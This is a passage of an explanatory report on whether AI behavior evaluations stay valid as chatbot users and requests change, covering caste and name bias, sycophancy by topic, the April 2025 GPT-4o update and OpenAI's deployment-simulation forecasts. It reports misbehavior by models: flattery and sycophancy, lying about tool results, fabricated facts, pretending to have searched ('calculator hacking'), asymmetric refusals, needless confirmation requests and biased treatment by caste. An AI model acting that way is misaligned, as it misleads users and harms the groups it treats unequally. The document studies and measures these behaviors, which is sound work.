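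Longer texts can even reverse the direction of the measured bias. In *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text*, Jeung, Jeon and colleagues (2024) asked five models to write essays on, for example, why women are better leaders than men, then swapped the groups. Across 11,948 prompts, the models tended to favor Black, Asian and Latin people over White people. GPT-4o declined to argue that men are better at problem-solving but agreed to argue that women are. When the researchers added an instruction not to rely on stereotypes, overall bias rose in all five models. Few people ask a chatbot for such essays, so these findings are weak evidence of how often the bias appears in everyday use. But a developer who tested only for the usual stereotypes and trained the model to avoid them might not look for bias in the other direction.

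### Names in real chats

Eloundou and colleagues avoided invented tasks by using 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers sent between late 2023 and early January 2024. They used a language model to sort the prompts into 66 tasks, such as debugging code or writing a story, and measured how often changing the user's name produced a harmful gender stereotype in each task.

On a random sample of chats, the rate was below 0.1% for each model. It varied considerably by task and was highest on the most open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, it was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models, but the five newer models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences between men's and women's names in the accuracy or clarity of GPT-4o mini's replies.

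If a model's stereotype rate is below 1% on every task, its average rate will stay below 1% however the mix of those tasks changes. A story-writing app built on one of the newer models might produce ten times as many stereotypes per chat as ChatGPT did, but still in fewer than 1 chat in 100. This makes the study some of the best evidence that a behavioral evaluation can stay valid after a large change in what people ask.

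The ceiling may not hold for a new population, however, because the 66 tasks covered only about 30% of prompts and new users could make requests that fit none of them. The rates also depend on how the model gets the name. The researchers measured the task rates with the name in ChatGPT's custom instructions, a short profile that the user writes. When GPT-4o mini got the name from Memory, which stores facts from earlier chats, the rates were about twice as high, so a cautious developer would put the ceiling nearer 2%.

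ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats at the time. If names had no effect in the other chats, a rate of 0.1% in chats with a name would be 0.015% across all chats. The overall rate could rise almost sevenfold if Memory supplied a name in every chat, even if users kept asking for the same things.

The results for race are less certain than those for gender because the grading model's judgments matched people's less closely. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names, and 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names. The measured racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes, although the models tended to recommend Asian restaurants to people with Asian names.

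OpenAI added internal evaluations of name bias after the study, and its later system cards describe a wider change in how it tests behavior. The *GPT-5 System Card* reports that recent models score almost perfectly on OpenAI's standard test of disallowed content, so the test no longer gives a useful signal of small improvements. The *GPT-5.1 System Card*, from November 2025, separates offline evaluations, called Production Benchmarks, from online measurements. The Production Benchmarks use deliberately hard conversations, while the online measurements track how common a risk is in current use and can capture shifts in users' behavior. OpenAI reported early online results for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A similar running measurement of name bias by task would show whether the rates from early 2024 still hold for current ChatGPT users.

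### Caste and the tests built in the United States

A test can't measure kinds of unfairness it wasn't designed to cover. In *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, a summary of the name study, OpenAI acknowledges that the study covered mostly English conversations, common US names, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. It left out caste, a hereditary social hierarchy that affects millions of people in India and elsewhere. Brahmins traditionally rank highest, and Dalits have long suffered discrimination and violence. Adding Indian names wouldn't have been enough, because Eloundou and colleagues varied only first names, and caste often shows in the surname.

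The same gap exists in BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that developers including Anthropic and Google have used to test their models for bias. It covers nine social dimensions chosen for English speakers in the United States, and caste isn't one of them. GPT-5 nano, a small version of GPT-5, scored 90.4% accuracy on BBQ, according to an entry in the vulnerability database AVID (2026). GPT-5 chose the stereotyped answer about three times in four on a test of 105 sentences about caste, according to La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *India ChatGPT perpetua i pregiudizi di casta*, an Italian news report on an investigation by MIT Technology Review.

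These two results come from different versions of GPT-5 and different kinds of questions, so the contrast between them is only suggestive. With 105 sentences, the margin of error on the caste figure is about 8 points either way. If each sentence offered two answers, a model with no preference would have picked the stereotype half the time, and GPT-5's result is well above that. The figure doesn't measure how often Indian users encounter caste stereotypes, since few of them ask a chatbot to fill in such sentences.

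The same investigation describes an incident closer to ordinary use. Dhiraj Singha, a Dalit sociologist, asked ChatGPT to polish an academic fellowship application, and it changed his surname to Sharma, a name associated with privileged castes. The investigation, excerpted by The Living Library, also notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described India as the company's second-largest market when GPT-5 launched.

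The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), a small audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude, found the problem outside OpenAI too. When asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office or the head of a research lab, all three models gave surnames associated with dominant castes. When asked who was doing manual scavenging, the outlawed but persisting practice of cleaning out human waste by hand, Grok answered "Ramesh Valmiki", a surname historically tied to communities forced into that work. None of the models refused or commented on the question. When asked to make a researcher's email more professional, Gemini removed the word "Dalit" from the author's opening self-description, while Grok was more likely to keep it. The audit reports individual replies, not rates, so chance may explain some of the differences between the models.

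Other papers report similar results. *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models* (2025), a working paper, reports that models were more likely to shortlist résumés with names from dominant castes. It also reports that attempts to increase the representation of marginalized castes could lead models to associate those castes with lower-paid jobs that require less education. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) reports that DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o favored dominant castes, such as Brahmins, over Dalits.

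Suitable tests have existed for some time. *Indian-BhED* (2023) contains pairs of sentences about caste and religion in India. One sentence in each pair fits a stereotype, such as that Brahmins are intelligent or that Dalits are dirty or criminal, and the other contradicts it. OpenAI later built a set of questions about India, described in *Introducing IndQA*, but it measures how well a model answers questions in Indian languages, not whether the model treats people alike when their surnames suggest different castes, such as Sharma (Brahmin) and Valmiki (Dalit).

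Reweighting an old score can't fill this gap, because a test like BBQ has no questions about caste. GPT-5's preference for caste stereotypes may have been there since its release. An evaluation without such questions could be accurate for users in Ohio but useless to an employer in Mumbai who wants to know how the model will treat job applicants.

### Models trained on one population's prompts

A developer whose users have changed can also retrain the model on the new users' prompts. Seegmiller and Preum measured how much difference this makes, using a method they call LENS. They worked with about 479,000 English prompts from WildChat, each paired with an OpenAI model's reply.

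1. They divided the conversations by date, by type of user or by region. They sorted users by how early they appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a small open-weight model on an "old" population, such as users in Tokyo, and another copy on a "new" one, such as users in California.
3. They gave both copies 100 fresh prompts from the new population and had GPT-4o choose the better reply or declare a tie.

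They repeated this for 192 combinations of old and new populations. They trained each of three base models (two sizes of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3) on prompts from each of 27 old populations, which made 81 models. The table compares those models with the ones trained on the new population. Similarity measures how alike the old and new prompts are on a scale from 0 to 1, and random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96. The percentages don't quite add up to 100.

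| Change in population | Similarity | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Different type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Different region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarize these results as "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the share of comparisons that the old-population models lost, averaged over the three kinds of change, not a 73% fall in quality. A loss counts the same whether the other reply was slightly or far better. The experiment also doesn't compare a model's performance on new prompts with its performance on old ones, so a model could serve the new users as well as it served the old ones and still lose most comparisons to a model trained specifically for the new users.

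When the models were split by time, the results were close to even. One Qwen model trained on data up to month 3 lost 53% of its comparisons on month 7 prompts and won 30% against a model trained on data up to month 7. Losses tended to grow as the time gap widened, and later prompts tended to be longer and contain more explicit instructions about format. But the design makes the effect of time look mild, because both models' training prompts come partly from the same early months. The models for different regions or types of user had no such overlap.

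That difference in design may help explain why the loss rate in the table was twice as high between types of user as between periods, even though prompts from different types of user were slightly more alike. The same mismatch appears between Tokyo and California. Their prompts had a similarity of 0.54, the same as the average between periods, but the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California's.

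Near-copies of prompts may also have helped the models trained on the new population. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but they noticed that people who send many prompts often reuse a template, so a model trained on a group's prompts could have seen near-copies of the test questions. Language may have contributed to the regional differences, since one of the Paris prompts they quote is in French despite the English filter. But Seegmiller and Preum tested every pair of user groups and every pair of regions in both directions. If some training sets had been better than others, the models trained on them would also have outperformed on the other population's prompts, and almost none did.

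GPT-4o judged the replies on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, so LENS measures how well a model follows instructions, not whether it is fair or honest. A more helpful reply can also be more flattering. The results are most relevant to a company that has fine-tuned a small model on requests from its first customers and is about to sign up very different ones. To find out whether false refusals or sycophancy would increase, the company would have to run the same model on both sets of prompts and grade the replies for those behaviors, much as researchers do when they replay WildChat conversations through newer models.

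## What deployed systems show about users and behavior

WildChat's conversations end in May 2024, and large chatbots' users and their requests have changed a great deal since then. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) document much of this change in *How People Use ChatGPT*. They ran automatic classifiers on about 1.1 million messages sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025, and separately classified active users' first names by gender. About 80% of the users they could classify had typically masculine names in the months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but only 48% did by June 2025. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, reports that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

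The requests changed considerably within a single year.

| Share of consumer messages | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to work | 53% | 73% |
| Writing and editing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, such as coding | 12% | about 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | just over 7% |
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | about 29% | about 29% |
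| Statements of views or feelings, with no request | just under 8% | 13.8% |

Daily messages grew almost sixfold between 2024 and 2025, so people sent more than three times as many work messages even though work's share fell from 47% to 27%. An evaluator who kept the 2024 mix of uses would give technical help more than twice its proper weight in 2025.

Chatterji and colleagues attribute the move away from work mainly to existing users changing what they used ChatGPT for, and less to new users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a study also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, found a similar change in individual users' histories. They recruited 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who uploaded 202,590 conversations. For 449 of these users, they compared the first three active months with the last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of conversations in which people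 mainly shared emotions, statements or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points, and it rose for 81% of the 449 users. The participants were mostly young people who do paid tasks online, so the size of the change may differ for other users.

One of the researchers read 400 of these expressive conversations and found that nearly all of them also asked for something. A user in India described a long-distance relationship at length, then asked whether the age gap was acceptable there. A test set that separates factual questions from emotional messages would contain few such conversations. An English-only test would also miss many expressive conversations. In India, 89% of the conversations in which users gave ChatGPT a task were in English, but only 69% of the expressive ones were.

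### Usage in 2026

More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Six months after signing up, the average user has tried twice as many kinds of task as in the first month. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, reports more than 1 billion users and a growing share of messages from people over 35 in nearly every country. That share rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year in France and Czechia. These figures cover accounts that individuals manage. Leaving out business and education accounts and the coding agent Codex understates use at work and in schools, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) notes.

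Claude's traffic can change just as quickly. The March edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, compared November 2025 with February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). On Claude.ai, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Winter holidays caused part of the fall in coursework, and a wave of new sign-ups brought in more casual users. However, almost all the work tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier samples. That is encouraging for reweighting, which fails when new users make kinds of requests that the old test never contained. But the task categories are broad enough to hide many new kinds of requests.

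The mix of conversations also changes within a week. Anthropic (2026) reports in the June edition that personal use makes up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends, when people more often ask about medical problems and look for emotional support. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week sample, like those in the earlier editions of the Index, can therefore misrepresent the month around it. Similar shifts in use may explain some of the week-to-week variation in OpenAI's misbehavior rates.

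What people ask of a model also depends on when, where and how they use it. Microsoft's *It's About Time* (2025) reports that health is the most common topic on Copilot's phone app at every time of day, and that conversations about relationships increase in February. When Microsoft (2026) analyzed over 500,000 health conversations from January, nearly one in five concerned someone's symptoms or condition. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that editing text accounts for almost a quarter of all use in the workplace version of Copilot. Anthropic finds that people in lower-income countries use Claude more for coursework, while people in richer ones use it more for work or personal matters. A company that launches a phone app or expands abroad should therefore expect different requests, even if it doesn't change the model.

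### Sycophancy by topic

These reports describe what people ask for but contain much less about how often models misbehave in response. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers both for one behavior, sycophancy. Anthropic sampled 1 million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them to unique users, leaving about 639,000. A classifier identified 37,657 of these, about 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded Claude's side of these conversations as sycophantic or not, based on whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly.

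Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In a typical failure, it agreed that the user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, so they contributed 3 of the 9 percentage points. The other 88% contributed the remaining 6, an average rate of 6.8%. The table shows what would happen if the share of relationship conversations doubled, the other topics shrank in proportion and every rate stayed the same.

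| Topic | Sycophancy rate | Share in 2026 | Points in 2026 | Share after doubling | Points after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 25% | 12% | 3.0 | 24% | 6.0 |
| All other guidance | 6.8% | 88% | 6.0 | 76% | 5.2 |
| Total | | 100% | 9.0 | 100% | 11.2 |

Doubling the share of a high-risk topic raises the overall rate only from 9% to about 11%. Relationships would have to make up about 60% of guidance conversations for the rate to reach 18%. The old figure would therefore stay fairly accurate for a general chatbot even after a large shift in topics, if the rates within topics stayed the same. It would be badly wrong for a company that used the same model in a relationship-advice app.

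The total number of sycophantic guidance conversations is more sensitive to changes in users than the rate is, because it also depends on how many people want guidance. With guidance at 6% of traffic and a 9% rate, there are about 5 sycophantic guidance conversations in every 1,000 conversations of any kind. If guidance grew to 12% of traffic and the rate stayed at 9%, there would be about 11.

Spirituality has the highest sycophancy rate, at 38%, but must be a small topic. Anthropic found more sycophantic conversations about relationships than about any other subject, which is possible only if spirituality made up less than 8% of the total. That share could grow with new users. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella grouped ChatGPT conversations by theme, religion emerged in Nigeria and Pakistan but not in India or Brazil. However, additional religious questions might not have the same 38% rate,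 because asking what a verse means is different from asking what to do with one's life.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which users pushed back and in 9% of those in which they didn't. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations and, on average, in 15% of those in other domains. Anthropic gives this as one reason for the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations, but six more conversations with pushback in every 100 would raise the rate by only about half a percentage point, and the gap is 18 points. Either pushback has a much stronger effect in relationship conversations, or the one-sided stories people tell in them matter more. The pushback figures also imply an overall sycophancy rate of about 10%, not 9%, and rounding doesn't fully account for the difference.

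The recomputed 11% is only an illustration, for three reasons. First, the sample pools conversations with different Claude models, and people choose models partly by task. On paid accounts, according to the March Economic Index, people used the Opus models for 55% of computing tasks but 45% of educational ones. A topic's rate may partly reflect which models people chose for it. Second, the grader was another Claude model, and Anthropic checked only a small subset of its judgments by hand. If the grader tends to classify sympathy as flattery, its judgments will exaggerate the gap in flattery rates between relationships and, say, personal finance. Third, people choose what to ask Claude. Those who already ask about their marriages may describe their problems differently from those who would start next year, so Claude may not flatter the newcomers in 25% of cases.

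### Rates by type of user

Ideally, an evaluator would have the same table broken down by type of user instead of topic, but developers publish few such figures. The usage reports break down traffic by age, country and language but don't give refusal or sycophancy rates for each group. The guidance study also splits its headline results by topic and pushback, not by country or by free and paid accounts.

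The nearest equivalent is in the March Economic Index, which compares people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with all other users. Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded, and the longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. They also brought different tasks, so Anthropic compared the two groups within the same narrow tasks, which reduced the gap to about 3 points. After further controls for the model, the type of use and the country, the gap was about 4 points.

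If that gap held and newcomers' share of conversations rose by 20 points, the success rate would fall by 0.8 points with the same models in use. This effect is small and might be temporary, since newcomers may learn to write better prompts and catch up. But the gap may instead exist because longer-standing users were always more skilled, or because people who had less success stopped using Claude and dropped out of the comparison. The success rate also measures helpfulness, so it can miss problems such as flattery, which may delight the user.

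### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The change was obvious within days, whereas most changes in a deployed model's behavior are too gradual for users to notice. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

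OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several training adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the adjustments weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

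OpenAI did not track sycophancy in any of the tests it required before releasing a model. Results from its standard tests looked good, as did those from an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to different users at the same time. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

OpenAI also said its users had changed, with requests for advice on intimate matters more common than a year earlier. It had not made this use a primary focus of its safety work. Chatterji and colleagues classified only 1.9% of messages as relationships and personal reflection, a category that excludes advice on health or careers. At June 2025 volumes, that is still about 50 million messages a day.

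The new model must have caused the sudden rise in flattery, because ChatGPT's users can't have changed much between one Thursday and the following Monday. The growing use of ChatGPT for personal advice made that flattery more dangerous and helps explain why a gap in OpenAI's testing mattered so much. But the release process had never produced a sycophancy result, so there was none to go out of date. A test built on requests from 2024 might well have caught the problem.

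In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, Jessica asks whether evaluation criteria will keep shifting as people find new uses for the models. OpenAI's response fits that worry, because the company added sycophancy to its release tests after the failure, when personal advice had already become a common use.

### A rising rate in Claude's feedback data

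In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a longer record to study conversations that could leave users less able to judge or act for themselves. They define three forms of "disempowerment potential". The model may distort a user's picture of reality, make moral judgments on the user's behalf, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. It most often distorts a user's picture of reality through sycophancy, for example by confirming a user's belief that colleagues are spying on them.

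In the study's first analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 graded 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, after a smaller model had screened out irrelevant ones. Severe distortion of reality was possible in 0.076% of conversations. Counting moderate cases and all three forms of distortion, the rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of conversations. If a tenth of all conversations moved from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

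To look further back, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because Anthropic keeps these for longer. The rate of moderate or severe cases rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The same classifiers graded the whole period, so a change of grader can't explain the rise.

A change in topics explains only part of the increase. The six riskiest topics all became more common, and the rates within them also rose, so both the mix part and the conditional-rate part of Kitagawa's formula were positive. But a topic as broad as relationships itself contains a mix of requests, as the hospital's requests to the office assistant did. A shift from requests about birthday messages to requests about violent partners would raise the topic's rate even if Claude handled each kind as before.

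There is some evidence of such a shift, as signs of vulnerability in users, such as acute distress or isolation, became more frequent over the year. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether more vulnerable people were giving feedback or the same people had grown more willing to confide in Claude. The sample may also have changed, because users have less failed code to complain about as models make fewer plain mistakes. Emotional conversations could then make up more of the feedback without becoming more common in everyday use.

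The model is another possible cause, since the sharp rise followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025. But a new model should produce a jump when people switch to it, and this rate climbed over several months. Sharma and colleagues conclude that several causes were probably at work and don't attribute the increase to any one of them.

They also found that the riskiest topics tended to have higher rates in the months when they were more popular. Popularity and rates may just have risen over the same year. But if the link is real, reweighting will underestimate the effect of a shift toward these topics, because it changes each topic's share of conversations while keeping its rate fixed. If relationship conversations doubled, the overall sycophancy rate would then be above 11%.

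### New users or a new model

An overall rate can stay almost level while both the users and the model change a lot. After the guidance study, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on artificial conversations about relationships. In a stress test that made the model continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, its sycophancy rate on relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6. Suppose the rate in ordinary use also halved, to 12.5%, while the share of conversations about relationships doubled. Relationships would still contribute 3 percentage points to the overall rate and other topics would contribute 5.2, so the overall rate would fall only from 9% to 8.2%.

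Separate rates for each topic would reveal both changes in this example. In practice the changes are harder to separate, because users respond to the product. After OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, the share of ChatGPT messages involving images and other media rose to 7.8%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a new model can change who uses Claude, who leaves feedback and how people behave in conversation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella tracked the same people and found a 13.7-point rise in expressive conversations, but ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 family over the same period. People may have confided more because they had grown used to chatbots or because the newer models responded better to personal messages.

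Within a conversation, the user's next message depends on the model's last one. People push back when they dislike an answer, so a more candid model may provoke more pushback and then face more pressure to give in. An analyst who treats pushback as a fixed trait of the users would overlook the model's part in causing it.

Random assignment solves much of this problem. An A/B test gives two models to similar users in the same week, so any difference between the groups that is larger than chance must come from the models, including their effect on how people respond. OpenAI ran such a test for the GPT-4o update, but it measured whether people liked the model. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with disempowerment potential, so approval is a poor measure of honesty. To detect sycophancy, the test would have needed to count sycophantic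 replies directly.

To isolate the effect of a change in users, a developer needs the opposite arrangement, in which one model serves two populations. Comparing a Friday with a Saturday comes close, because the model, system prompt and filters usually stay the same while personal use of Claude rises from about 35% to nearly 50% of conversations. By grading a sample from each day, the developer could measure how much a real shift in requests changes the rates of a behavior, and whether the rates within each topic hold steady. The developer would learn less about newcomers, since many of the people asking for advice on Saturday were also drafting emails on Friday.

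## Forecasting behavior by replaying real conversations

Before releasing a model, OpenAI can test it on real conversations that users had with the previous model, a method it calls *deployment simulation*. It removes the last reply from each conversation and has the new model write another. The share of bad replies among the new ones serves as a forecast of how often the model will misbehave after release. The method can also test one model on conversations from two different periods under the same conditions, a comparison that live systems rarely allow.

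### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues, who tested the method at OpenAI, use X → Y to mean that model X answers conversations that users had with model Y. For example, 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 writes the replies in conversations that users had with GPT-5.2. The procedure has five steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from Y's recent traffic. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message, which is called the prefix, and delete everything after it.
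2. Have X write the next reply, in a setting as close to the real product as possible.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grader for each behavior and use it to measure r(X → Y), the share of X's replies that show the behavior. This is the forecast of r(X), the rate once X is in use.
5. After release, run the same graders on X's real traffic and compare the two rates.

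The conversations stay the same when the model changes, so any rise or fall the method forecasts comes from the model. The forecast will be wrong to the extent that X's users send different messages from Y's, even if everything else works perfectly.

Like the name-swapping test of Eloundou and colleagues, the method generates only one reply per conversation and does not simulate what the user would have written next. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

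### Four releases and twenty behaviors

The main test used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, sexual content and help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as making up facts, misstating what a tool returned, or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. The list did not include false refusal or unequal treatment of users, so the results cover honesty and requests a model should decline, but do not directly cover fairness. OpenAI notes that the same method could estimate any property of a model's replies.

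The sample left out a lot of traffic:

- ChatGPT Enterprise, which companies buy for their staff
- the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models
- the coding agent Codex
- OpenAI's own employees
- Temporary Chats
- conversations with file attachments
- users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their predictions publicly on March 6, 2026, and revised them on April 20 after making the simulation more realistic. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the measured rates until April 21, so they revised the predictions without knowing the results.

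The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as GPT-5.2. The other used failure rates on the hard prompts in OpenAI's Production Benchmarks. Because those prompts overstate everyday failure rates, the researchers fitted a line for each behavior to convert the benchmark rate into an everyday rate. They fitted each line to only three earlier models, and the hard prompts covered only nine kinds of disallowed content.

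### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Nine kinds of disallowed content across three new releases gave 27 comparisons between the simulation and the hard prompts. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13, and the hard prompts in 7. Across all 27, including changes too small to matter much, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16. For large changes in all the tracked behaviors, including dishonesty, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

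Extremism accounts for part of the gap between 12 and 7. No model failed any of the hard prompts in that category, so the scores tied at every release, and Williams and colleagues counted all three ties as misses. Such ties are a real weakness in a test, but the simulation's own forecasts for extremism were fragile. For GPT-5.1, it forecast a rise from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, or about one extra reply in 200,000 conversations. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10.

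Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The researchers measured errors as a factor, so if the real rate is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both off by a factor of 2. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. The forecast and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some of these behaviors are hundreds of times as common as others, so even a rough idea of which ones were common would produce a high correlation.

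Assuming that rates would not change was a strong baseline. The table shows 8 of the 20 behaviors, in cases per 100,000 replies. The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for the first four and less accurate for the last four.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
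| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. That forecast was 21 times too low. Forecasts that assumed no change were off by at most about 6-fold across the 20 behaviors.

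To compare the methods overall, the researchers scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right. For a forecast rate p, and K cases in N real replies,

score = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

The simulation had a lower (better) score than the no-change assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse. If luck alone had decided which method won on each behavior, the simulation would have done at least this well about 66% of the time (p = 0.66), so the test gives no evidence that it beats assuming no change.

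This overall result depends heavily on a few common behaviors. The simulation's large gain on lying about tools almost exactly offset its large loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit. The result also changed as the researchers corrected mistakes. On April 20 the p-value was 0.20, partly because someone had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was.

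The simulation did better against the hard prompts, with a better score for six of nine behaviors (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

They stress that the simulation beat the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates moved by a factor of 1.5 or more. Developers most need to know about these behaviors, but nobody can pick them out before release, and the assumption of no change is bound to do badly on behaviors selected because they changed. The simulation was the better forecast for three of the other nine. A developer with both forecasts could reasonably investigate when the simulation predicts a large change, and otherwise expect the old rate to continue.

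The method can also reveal behaviors that nobody has thought to measure. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the simulated replies would have found it before release. For GPT-5.4, a search of real conversations found nothing new. If the search catches any behavior that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, this result rules out new misbehavior at rates of about 3 in 100,000 or more. At that rate, about 20 cases would be expected, and only about one in 200 samples of this size would contain fewer than ten. The assumption that the search catches such behavior is hard to check, since calculator hacking is the only new misbehavior that has been available to test it on.

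### Separating changed conversations from an unrealistic replay

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can fail because its users held different conversations from GPT-5.2's, or because the replay didn't reproduce the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these by running GPT-5.4 on both sets of conversations. They could then compare three rates:

- r(5.4 → 5.2), GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast
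- r(5.4 → 5.4), GPT-5.4 replaying its own conversations
- r(5.4), GPT-5.4 in real use

Comparing the forecast with r(5.4 → 5.4) shows the effect of the change in conversations, because the model and the test environment are the same. Comparing r(5.4 → 5.4) with r(5.4) shows the effect of the environment, because the model and the population are the same. The two ratios multiply to give the whole error:

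r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)] × [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

Suppose the three rates for some behavior, in the order listed, are 20, 30 and 60 per 100,000. The change in conversations raises the rate by a factor of 1.5, and the unrealistic environment halves the measured rate, so the forecast is a third of the rate in real use. If the rate in real use had been 20, the two errors would have canceled and the forecast would have been exactly right by luck.

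The environment caused the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main reason was that they generated replies with different software from the software that runs ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since fixed. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any of the 20 behaviors would have been about 2.5-fold.

That figure is some of the most direct evidence on how quickly a behavioral evaluation expires. Comparing r(5.4 → 5.2) with r(5.4 → 5.4) keeps the model fixed and changes only the conversations, as the definition of expiry requires. The two samples were about ten weeks apart on average, and the older one included the winter holidays. Over that time, the change in conversations altered GPT-5.4's rate of each behavior by at most about 2.5-fold.

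The real effect of users may be smaller than 2.5-fold, because the samples contain few cases of the rarer behaviors. A behavior with a rate of 5 in 100,000 appears about ten times in 200,000 conversations, and two counts of about ten can easily differ by a factor of 1.6 by chance. The prefixes also contain earlier replies from whichever model the user was talking to, so part of the difference between the two sets of conversations comes from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rather than from their users.

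Even so, a behavior measured at 10 in 100,000 could rise to 25 in 100,000 without any change to the model, which would matter to a developer who had promised to keep the rate below a fixed limit.

### Variation while one model is in use

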